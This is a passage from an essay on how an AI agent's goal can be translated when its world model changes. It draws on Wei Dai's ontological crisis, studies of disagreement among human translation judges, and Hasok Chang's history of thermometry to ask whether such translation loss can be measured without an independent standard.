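Let B₀ be the cases that people have labelled yes, and B₁ the cases in which the new reporter answers yes. Neither set contains a wrong yes, so their union, B₀ ∪ B₁, doesn't either. We can add the new cases to the labelled ones and run the method again. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, people can label 100 of them, and the true answer is yes in 300 of the rest. Each round finds at least one of the 300, so finding them all takes at most 300 rounds. The true answer in the remaining 600 must then be no.

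This reasoning assumes that in every round we can train a predictor whose internal computation contains what the reporter needs. If there are infinitely many cases, the process might also never reach some of them. The reasoning also depends heavily on there never being a wrong yes. If each round has a 1 per cent chance of a wrong yes, the chance of completing 100 rounds without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Each wrong yes then becomes a label in later rounds.

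If the process works, it applies our concept correctly even in the strangest cases. But people often adjust a concept to fit a strange case, and how they adjust it depends on what they want the concept for. For example, the organisers of a paragliding event might sort pilots into licensed and unlicensed, then have to decide where to put an expert who gained their experience abroad. The labels recorded only facts about easy cases, so it is unclear how the process could have learned which adjustments we would want.

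The argument's best example is a robot surgeon that turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the molecules of living things have a handedness, as gloves do, so the mirrored dog cannot digest any food on Earth and will starve. An owner who had never heard of this property would label the dog healthy, and even an autopsy would reveal nothing odd. If the surgeon mirrored the diamond in the vault instead, it would still be a diamond, and nobody would mind. A method therefore has to treat mirroring as fatal to the dog, even though moving or rotating the dog is harmless and so is mirroring the diamond. Designers could forbid the method to extend any concept to mirror images, but there will be other changes they did not foresee.

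The example shows less about values than it seems to. An owner who learned the fact that the dog will starve would stop calling it healthy, without consulting any new value. Our values come in when the method has to pick out that fact from the countless ways the mirrored dog differs from the original, including the side its heart is on. A useful reporter would mention the food but could leave out the position of the heart.

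Critics reply that the argument assumes the hard part. If "is the diamond in the vault?" has a true answer in every case, our concept of a diamond must already be complete. If the set includes cases where the question's meaning is unclear, we should doubt from the start that any method could meet both requirements. If the set excludes those cases, the process never reaches them and doesn't need information about how we would settle them.

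A related reply is that the reporter may leave some cases undecided. If someone takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and rebuilds it, the reporter could answer "ambiguous", and a planner that requires a definite yes would choose a different plan. Many cases have a clear answer that people cannot see, such as the theft behind the tampered camera, and a method that settled only those would be valuable. Defenders of the argument answer that a reporter must reflect our values even to classify the right cases as ambiguous, since the mirrored dog, for example, would not seem like a borderline case to its owner.

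Allowing judges to answer "ambiguous" is still an improvement, because the measure then doesn't have to assign an answer where there isn't a clear one, though defenders are right that it would miss the dog. Suppose judges can give a definite verdict on 90 of 100 situations, and the translated goal agrees with them in 88 of those. The goal is then wrong in at least 2 of the 100 situations and at most 12. The designers can reduce the maximum by keeping the agent out of the ten unclear situations.

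### Judges have world models too

The dog's owner went wrong because the surgeon had a richer model of the world. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, asks how people cope with this kind of gap. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around a house and whose goal refers to everyday objects such as coins. When a prankster replaces its world model with one based on particle physics, its utility function no longer receives the inputs it requires, and the robot crashes.

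People keep functioning when they learn physics. Dai thinks they keep their everyday model and the values stated in it, and add rules of thumb that draw on physics for particular purposes. Someone can accept that a friend consists of particles without ever deciding which movements of particles amount to pain. In the everyday model, pain is more like a tag attached to a person.

People can therefore judge everyday cases confidently without being able to offer a translation. They may lose that confidence when the tags no longer apply, as with a mind that runs on unfamiliar hardware or a person who exists in many copies. Dai suggests that there may be no translation principled enough to satisfy us.

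Some commenters on the post saw no crisis. One said that learning apples are made of atoms had caused no difficulty in eating them. Another thought the problem was too many acceptable translations rather than too few. But apples are an easy case. When asked for a real moral problem of this kind, one participant raised the question of when a fetus or a baby can feel pain that matters morally, and whether animals can. *Ontological Crises (2018)* criticizes writers on the subject for usually choosing examples where it is fairly obvious what people would want. That people can easily interpret the right end of a corridor is therefore poor evidence of how they would do with harder cases.

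Learning more can also change the judge. One of Dai's commenters described losing the belief that the universe has a meaning, becoming depressed, and then finding an outlook "better than what I had before". This person's approval of the change can be sincere, but it is a form of ratification. A judge may not understand the new states without adopting the new picture, and may lose the old values by adopting it. Early notes help here, as they did with the socket, provided that someone can still tell what their author would have thought of the new facts.

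### How well people judge ordinary translations

Evaluators of machine translation also have to judge how much of an original survives translation. Many people know both languages, which gives these evaluators an advantage that judges of a translated goal may lack. They either ask bilingual people to mark errors and give scores, or compare the translation with a reference translation, usually written by a human.

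Even professionals give quite different scores. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) asked professional translators to rate translations from English into Japanese from 0 to 100. In the main experiment, two translators who rated the same text differed by 17 to 20 points on average, depending on how many translations they saw at once. A translator who rated the same text twice gave scores 8 to 14 points apart. When translators saw three translations at once, the best and worst of the ten translation systems (one of them a human) were about 19 points apart. Averaging over many texts still gave a fairly stable ranking, which helps a company choose between systems but is less useful to a designer who needs a judgment about one goal.

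In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers often treat 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. On data from the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), agreement among human annotators was below 0.667 for nearly all of the 14 language pairs. The annotators also often disagreed about where the errors were, scoring 0.45 on a scale where 1 would mean that they always marked overlapping passages.

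The exception was Egyptian Arabic, where alpha was above 0.90. About 60 per cent of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the wrong variety, and annotators had instructions to score these zero. Language models with the same instructions gave them high scores because the meaning was accurate. The annotators agreed because they followed a rule about what counts as an error. If the instructions had allowed either variety, the annotators might have agreed just as well on much higher scores.

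The choice of judges can change the ranking too. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) compared three groups who assessed the same eight Russian translations of English texts, one by a human and seven by leading systems. The WMT annotators and the in-house evaluators used the same method, while the expert translators used a more detailed one.

| Judges | Median time per passage | Errors found per passage | Human translation's rank by errors | Human translation's rank by overall score |
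|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 1st | 3rd |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 4th | 3rd |
| Expert translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 3rd | 1st |

Some of this movement is noise, since the WMT annotators' overall scores could not reliably separate seven of the eight translations. But the experts found about seven times as many errors as the WMT annotators, which suggests that hurried judges miss most errors. Popov and colleagues also conclude that the best systems may now be more accurate than human translators, though their translations still read less naturally. If so, the ranking depends on how much weight accuracy and naturalness are each given, just as the size of a goal's loss depends on the choice of distance.

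Judges do much better with gross errors. In *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), native speakers compared pairs of translations, one of which the researchers had deliberately corrupted. They preferred the clean version 99.8 per cent of the time and called the rest ties. Human judges may therefore be good at rejecting a translation of the goal that sends the agent to the wrong end of the corridor, but poor at telling a 10 per cent loss from a 20 per cent loss.

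### When the reference decides the score

Comparing each translation with a fixed reference removes the variation between judges but makes the result depend on the reference. Kim and colleagues found that the human reference was the best translation in five of six WMT language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three they examined for 2024. Across the three years, between 19 and 87 per cent of reference passages contained at least one error, depending on the languages. When they replaced names in the references, such as "Vicente Siso" with "Pablo Picasso", up to 8 of the 36 possible pairs of the nine systems changed order. With the most robust scoring programs, only one to three pairs did.

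Judging against a reference can also penalise a good alternative. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation (2020)* discusses a contest in which people judged German-to-English translations against a human reference. A second human translation may have lost marks just for differing from that reference. For summaries, *References Matter (2025)* found that two common scoring methods, which count shared runs of words, often rank systems differently when one plausible set of human summaries replaces another. Rankings from other scoring methods changed less.

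A study of data labelling comes closest to the zero that every map gives itself. Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, examined a project in which people marked personal information in customer-service texts in six languages. Two annotators, A and B, had labelled almost every text, and the project had released one official set of labels. Experts had independently relabelled a sample. Kulshreshtha and colleagues left the annotators' work unchanged and scored it against each set in turn:

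| Annotator | Score against the official labels | Score against the experts' labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 91.62 | 86.67 |
| B | 88.79 | 86.79 |

A appears clearly better than B by the official labels, but the two are almost equal by the experts' labels. In Hindi, A led by 3.97 points on the official labels and trailed by 1.30 on the experts', although the second gap was small enough to be chance. The results differed because the software, by default, almost always kept A's answer when A and B disagreed and nobody reviewed the case. The official labels were therefore partly copied from A, and A scored well against them for the same reason that U∘φ scores perfectly when φ is the standard. Users of the labels could not have known this because the project had not documented the default.

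### What agreement among judges is worth

Agreement between judges is the strongest evidence that they are right when their errors are independent. For the two translators of the corridor, agreement raised the chance of a correct reading from 80 to about 94 per cent. Suppose instead that in half of all cases both translators rely on the same assumption, such as that goals about corridors are goals about walls, and so give the same answer. They agree with probability 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.68 = 0.84, and both are right with probability 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.64 = 0.72. When they agree, they are therefore right 0.72/0.84, or about 86 per cent, of the time.

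Automatic judges can share errors in the same way. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used scoring programs to choose the best of many machine translations for each of 3,277 documents. A language detector found that 154 of the chosen texts were in the wrong language, most of them fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. The researchers then took the three best-scoring candidates for each document and chose the one most similar to the other two, which still left 87 texts in the wrong language. If several candidates are in Russian, each makes the others more likely to be chosen.

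The value of the judges' agreement depends as much on what they agree about as on whether their errors are independent. If several programmers wrote the corridor goal together and each separately recalls the charging socket, their agreement is good evidence that an agent at the right end has lost it. Suppose instead that they all decide to count carbon-14 diamonds. The agent then has a clear instruction, but their agreement does not show that the old goal already covered the case.

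Judges can also agree because they all lack the same fact. A hundred dog owners might all call the mirrored dog healthy, then all change their minds on hearing that it cannot digest its food. Designers can look for such reversals by giving judges more facts and more time. The later verdicts will often deserve more trust, but without an independent standard, anyone who says so has to explain what makes them better, as physicists once did with thermometers.

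## Can a measurement be trusted when no independent standard exists?

For over a century, physicists could check a thermometer's readings only against other thermometers, yet their measurements still improved. According to the last reply to the argument, which is modeled on this history, measuring the loss is circular, but that does not make the measurement untrustworthy.

### Three fluids that disagree

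The philosopher Hasok Chang tells the history of temperature measurement in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*. NYU lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, describe what Chang calls the problem of nomic measurement, where "nomic" means "involving a law". We want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature, that we cannot observe directly, so we infer it from a quantity Y that we can observe, such as the height of mercury in a tube. To do this, we need a law of the form X = f(Y), which in this case describes how mercury expands as it gets hotter. But to test that law, we would already have to know X.

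The problem is a practical one because fluids expand differently. Suppose we have thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water. On each, we mark the freezing point of water as 0 and the boiling point as 100, and divide the distance between them into equal degrees. In the same five baths, they read:

| Fluid | Bath 1 | Bath 2 | Bath 3 | Bath 4 | Bath 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
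| Alcohol | 0 | 22 | 44 | 70 | 100 |
| Water | 0 | 5 | 26 | 57 | 100 |

Choosing between mercury and water differs from choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which Davidson thought harmless, because converting between those scales keeps equal steps equal. From bath 2 to bath 3 and from bath 3 to bath 4, the mercury reading rises by 25 degrees each time, but the water reading rises by 21 and then by 31.

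Jean-André De Luc, an eighteenth-century natural philosopher from Geneva, looked for an outside standard by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating how hot the mixture should be. On a scale where water boils at 80, in a mixture that should have been at 40, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2. De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But his calculation assumed that equal amounts of heat always warm water by equal amounts. The chemist John Dalton rejected this assumption, and nobody could test it without a thermometer they already trusted.

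### Regnault's test

In the 1840s, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, as they must if that type gives true temperatures. He tested this by varying details that should not matter. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354 and one made of crystal read 360.5. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees. Regnault rejected mercury thermometers for high temperatures and adopted air thermometers.

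Granados Mateo (2026) stresses in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault's test showed the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, not that it was correct. Someone could always think of another detail to vary, so Regnault had to judge when the agreement was good enough. The test also assumes that a real quantity has only one value in a given situation. Chang thinks that neither logic nor experience can justify this principle, but that we cannot accept as real anything that violates it.

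Regnault's air thermometer contained mercury thermometers, which measured the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes. This introduced little error, because the tubes held little air and stayed at moderate temperatures, where mercury and air thermometers give nearly the same readings. The air thermometer was therefore still the better instrument, and it revealed flaws in mercury thermometers even though it relied on them.

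Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. People first judged heat by touch, and they trusted expanding fluids to measure it because the expansion roughly matched what they felt. They then used the fluids to correct judgments made by touch. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac 2019) gives the example of caves, which feel colder in summer than in winter but are actually warmer.

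Another of Chang's examples, which NYU's notes describe, shows how iteration can remove an error. Daniel Fahrenheit wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the mixing vessel warmed or cooled it. The vessel would do no harm if it started at the temperature of the mixture, which was the unknown. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the two liquids, measuring the mixture, bringing the vessel to that temperature and repeating the experiment. Suppose we mix two litres of water at 90 degrees with one litre at 30, in a vessel that absorbs as much heat as another litre of water. The true answer is 70. Starting the vessel at 60 gives

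(2 · 90 + 30 + 60) / 4 = 67.5

A starting value of 67.5 gives about 69.4 after one round and about 69.8 after two. Each round removes three quarters of the remaining error, and nobody has to know the answer in advance.

### Connecting a quantity to its measurement

"Coordination" is philosophers' term for the link between a quantity in a theory and the procedures for measuring it. In *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, Tal (2013) describes how the physicist Ernst Mach treated coordination as a convention. Mach held that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until we choose one as the standard, because "equal steps of temperature" has no definite meaning until then. Tal objects that this neglects the experiments behind such choices. Scientists adopted air as the standard after detailed work on which thermometers gave reproducible results.

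Tal describes Chang and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen as holding that scientists answer "what is temperature?" and "what counts as measuring it?" together, using each answer to improve the other. This circularity seems vicious only if one demands a starting point free of assumptions.

In *Let's Take the Metaphysical Bull by the Horns*, van Fraassen adds that a quantity exists only if all the proper ways of measuring it agree, within their precision. Classical physicists thought a rocket's flight had a single duration, which any good clock could measure. Einstein showed that clocks in relative motion give different results, so van Fraassen concludes that duration in the classical sense does not exist.

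### Two tests for a measure of loss

We can apply a version of Regnault's test to goals by checking whether measures built on different reference ontologies rank translations in the same order. Counting the errors in a goal for the weather machine fails this test, because switching to Miller's vocabulary reverses the order of the two candidate goals. If the choice of vocabulary should not matter, the count is as unreliable as mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass.

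Two measures may disagree because each is right about something different, so we can only apply the test after deciding which differences should not matter. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) compares measures of what a causal model loses when it is simplified. One measure checks whether the two models agree once the detailed model's results have been simplified. Another checks how well the simple model can reproduce the detailed results. In a simulation, the two measures led to different simplifications. The full model gave non-smokers a 0.68 probability of a car accident. Replacing part of the model with the simplification chosen using the first measure lowered this to 0.26, while the one chosen using the second lowered it to 0.43. The second simplification was better for estimating this probability, but the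 first was better for sorting patients for further examination.

Disagreement between measures also leaves open which one is wrong. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) trained two models to infer temperature from different, partly overlapping sets of sensors. Their average errors were similar, but the gap between their readings varied systematically with the temperature. Žliobaitė concludes that the measurement is ill-defined and that we cannot declare one model valid and the other invalid. The dataset included the temperature itself, so the disagreement discredited the models as instruments without casting doubt on whether there was a temperature to measure. Disagreement between measures of lost goal content could likewise leave open whether there is a fact about the loss.

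A second test compares two small changes of model with one large change. If an agent moves from model A to model B and then to model C, the goal's loss from A to C should be no greater than the sum of the losses at each step. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, require this of any measure of what a causal model loses. In their example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. One simplification removes the influence of the second machine, and the next removes the influence of the first. They compared the models' predictions when both machines are on their highest setting. The Kullback-Leibler divergence fails the test, because the losses at the two steps are 0.22 and 0.39, but the loss from the original model to the last is 1.52. In other examples, the loss from the first model to the last can be made arbitrarily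 large even when the loss at each step is arbitrarily small.

De Blanc's search uses the same divergence, so a good fit at every change of model does not guarantee a good fit between the first model and the last. Rischel and Weichwald recommend the Jensen-Shannon distance instead. They prove that, with this measure, the error for the whole sequence is never more than the sum of the errors for its steps. In the same example, the errors are 0.20 and 0.22 for the steps and 0.37 for the whole.

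### A rule that fails and a mistake that passes

Some measures of lost goal content fail the two-step test in the corridor. Suppose the agent first learns that the 28-metre corridor has five locations of equal length, and later that it has seven of equal length. A plausible translation rule matches each new location to the old location with the nearest centre. The measure counts the new locations whose values differ from those the rule assigns.

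In the seven-location model, the centre of location 6 is 22 metres from the left wall. The nearest centre in the original four-location model is location 4's, at 24.5 metres, so location 6 is worth 1. If we instead go through the five-location model, the nearest centre there is location 4's, at 19.6 metres. The centre nearest to that one in the original model is location 3's, at 17.5 metres, so location 6 is worth 0.

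An agent that translates its goal at each change therefore ends up valuing only location 7. The measure gives a loss of 0 for each of the two changes, but a loss of 1 between the original goal and the final one. Two losses of zero cannot add up to one, so at least one of these scores is wrong. We can reject the measure without knowing where the programmer wanted the agent to stand. The zeros could be due to rounding, just as a ruler marked only in centimetres can miss two small changes that add up to a visible one, but then a score of zero wouldn't mean that the goal lost nothing.

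The table compares this rule with four others:

| How the rule matches locations | Target with five locations | Target with seven, by way of five | Target with seven, directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest centre | 5 | 7 | 6 and 7 |
| Right end to right end | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Same number from the left | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Left and right swapped at every change | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Left and right swapped only when translating from the original model | 1 | 1 | 1 |

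The rule that swaps left and right at every change fails the test because the second swap undoes the first. But suppose an engineer mislabelled the motors and lamps of only the agent's first body. Every translation from the original model then contains the same mistake, and translations between later models contain none. The resulting rule, the last in the table, passes the test perfectly even though it sends the agent to the wrong end of the corridor.

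Three of the five rules pass, and each sends the agent to a different place. Chang recognises that the same could have happened with thermometers. If two types had both passed Regnault's test but disagreed, the test would not have shown which was right.

An empty translation can also pass. If a rule sends every new location to old location 1, the goal is worth 0 everywhere, whether the agent translates it in one step or two. Rischel and Weichwald have to separately exclude a distance that is always zero. Zennaro and colleagues found that their first measure gives a perfect score to a simplified model with only one state, which carries no information.

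### What would reveal a mistake in a goal?

Regnault started from a better position than the agent's designers. All three thermometers in the table of fluids rank any two baths in the same order, and differ only in how much hotter they show one to be than the other. For the agent, measures based on the right-end reading and the fourth-location reading differ even in which translation they rank as better.

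Temperature is also part of many laws, so an error in measuring it shows up in other results. Henry Cavendish measured the freezing point of mercury by assuming that mercury contracts regularly until it freezes. Claude Pouillet later measured it with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which produces a voltage that depends on temperature. Granados Mateo explains that none of these instruments was well justified at such low temperatures, but they all gave about −40 degrees. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, and experiments with James Joule helped connect that definition to real gas thermometers.

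A mistake about a goal may not show up in this way. An agent at the wrong end of the corridor can predict every sensor reading correctly. The closest thing to a law here is the connection between the goal and its purpose. If the programmer chose the charging socket to keep the battery charged, an agent that takes the goal to be the right-hand end of the corridor will let the battery run down, and a meter will show it. A note from the day the programmer set the goal, or a record of where the programmer had previously moved the agent by hand, could confirm the diagnosis. The designers could then correct the translation and use it to interpret their other instructions about the corridor, much as Regnault used mercury to help build an air thermometer.

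Testing a translation by its practical results works less well for things that people value for their own sake. If the designers want diamonds only for cutting tools, they can test whether carbon-14 diamonds cut. If they simply want diamonds to exist, no tool will fail because they counted the wrong stones. Their other values may still provide some evidence, for example if they have always treated two stones that look the same as equally good. But they can give up that habit as easily as they can reject the translation.

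Tal has a similar doubt about questionnaires that measure well-being. Researchers can ask whether the questionnaires measure the right thing, or define well-being by whichever questionnaires agree best. Tal doubts that repeated refinement can settle the matter as it did for temperature, because the answer also depends on ethical considerations that vary with context. Goals seem more like well-being than temperature in this respect.

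### Does there have to be a fact about the loss?

A coherentist, who holds that beliefs justify each other without a foundation, can answer that the designers don't need such a fact. Chang argues that truth cannot be a usable test of progress, because nobody can compare a measurement with the truth directly. We can only check whether a new standard is more consistent or precise than the last, or explains more. Van Fraassen likewise thinks that "temperature" refers to part of a theoretical model, and that the theory succeeds if measurements agree with the model. On this view, the designers should start with their best translation, test it against everything connected with the goal, and revise whatever fits worst. The amount lost is then whatever the measures that remain after revision agree on.

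Isaac accepts the history but thinks that some agreement reveals facts about the world. Early in the twentieth century, Jean Perrin estimated the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance from the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid, and Robert Millikan estimated it from the movement of charged oil drops. The two methods relied on different theories, yet gave similar numbers. By 2014, physicists knew this number to at least nine significant figures. People cannot decide that two measured numbers will match, as they can decide to redraw a category to include an awkward case. If measures of goal loss based on independent evidence converged as closely, there would be strong reason to think they were measuring something real. None of the measures considered so far has a record like this.

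A sceptic can reply that agreement is sometimes weak evidence. Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank, and critics proposed other methods whose results differed from his. According to NYU's notes, Chang thinks each rival standard was as poorly founded as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. The sceptic can add that Fahrenheit's procedure reaches 70 degrees whatever the vessel's starting temperature, while repeatedly translating a goal can preserve whichever reading the designers started with. For example, the right-end rule keeps the agent at the right end however many locations it discovers, and the rule that counts from the left keeps it at location 4.

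The coherentist can respond that the designers have discovered two quantities where they expected one, as physicists did with mass, and can report the loss on each reading. This is reasonable for a report, but the agent still has to act on one reading. If the programmer had a reason for the goal, such as the socket, further evidence can favour one reading, and the coherentist's method has a good chance of finding it. For carbon-14 diamonds, the evidence may leave several consistent translations. Physicists could adopt air as a standard and let later experiments correct them, but if designers build an agent around one of these translations, its later success at making diamonds under that translation will not show that they chose correctly.
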